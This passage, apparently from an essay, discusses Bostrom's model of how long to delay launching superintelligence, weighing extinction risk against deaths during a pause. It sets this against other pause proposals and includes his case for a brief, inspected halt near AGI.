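| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. But the best time to launch under the model can still carry a high risk, about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's later versions allow for people who care less about distant years or who value extra years less as their lives get longer. These changes lengthen many of the delays, but he finds that the general pattern holds.

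The old and the ill would benefit most from an early launch, while young and healthy people have more time to wait for a safer one. Many people also want their children, their country or humanity to outlive them. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives and friends may roughly cancel out, because people love their parents as well as their children. He leaves out the wish for humanity to survive, which would favour a longer delay. The possibility of a future that people would find worse than death would also favour waiting longer.

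His argument does show that some people would die because of a long pause. Plan A would delay superintelligence by ten years, and at today's death rate, about 620 million people, or 7.6% of the world's population, would die in that time. Even if an earlier superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay would save more of the people alive today if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 7.6 percentage points. Gan's racing model implies a much larger reduction, but someone who puts the risk at 2% could not justify the delay by counting present lives alone.

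Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before using it widely. Researchers could learn most about safety at that stage, because they could study the actual system and use it in their work. If the United States and China were level at that point, he thinks they might both suspend large training runs temporarily, perhaps with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centres were idle. By then, however, the kind of model that Barnett wants governments to prevent would already exist. Bostrom worries that a longer or stricter ban could become permanent, drive work into secret military projects or require controls that lead to a global totalitarian system.
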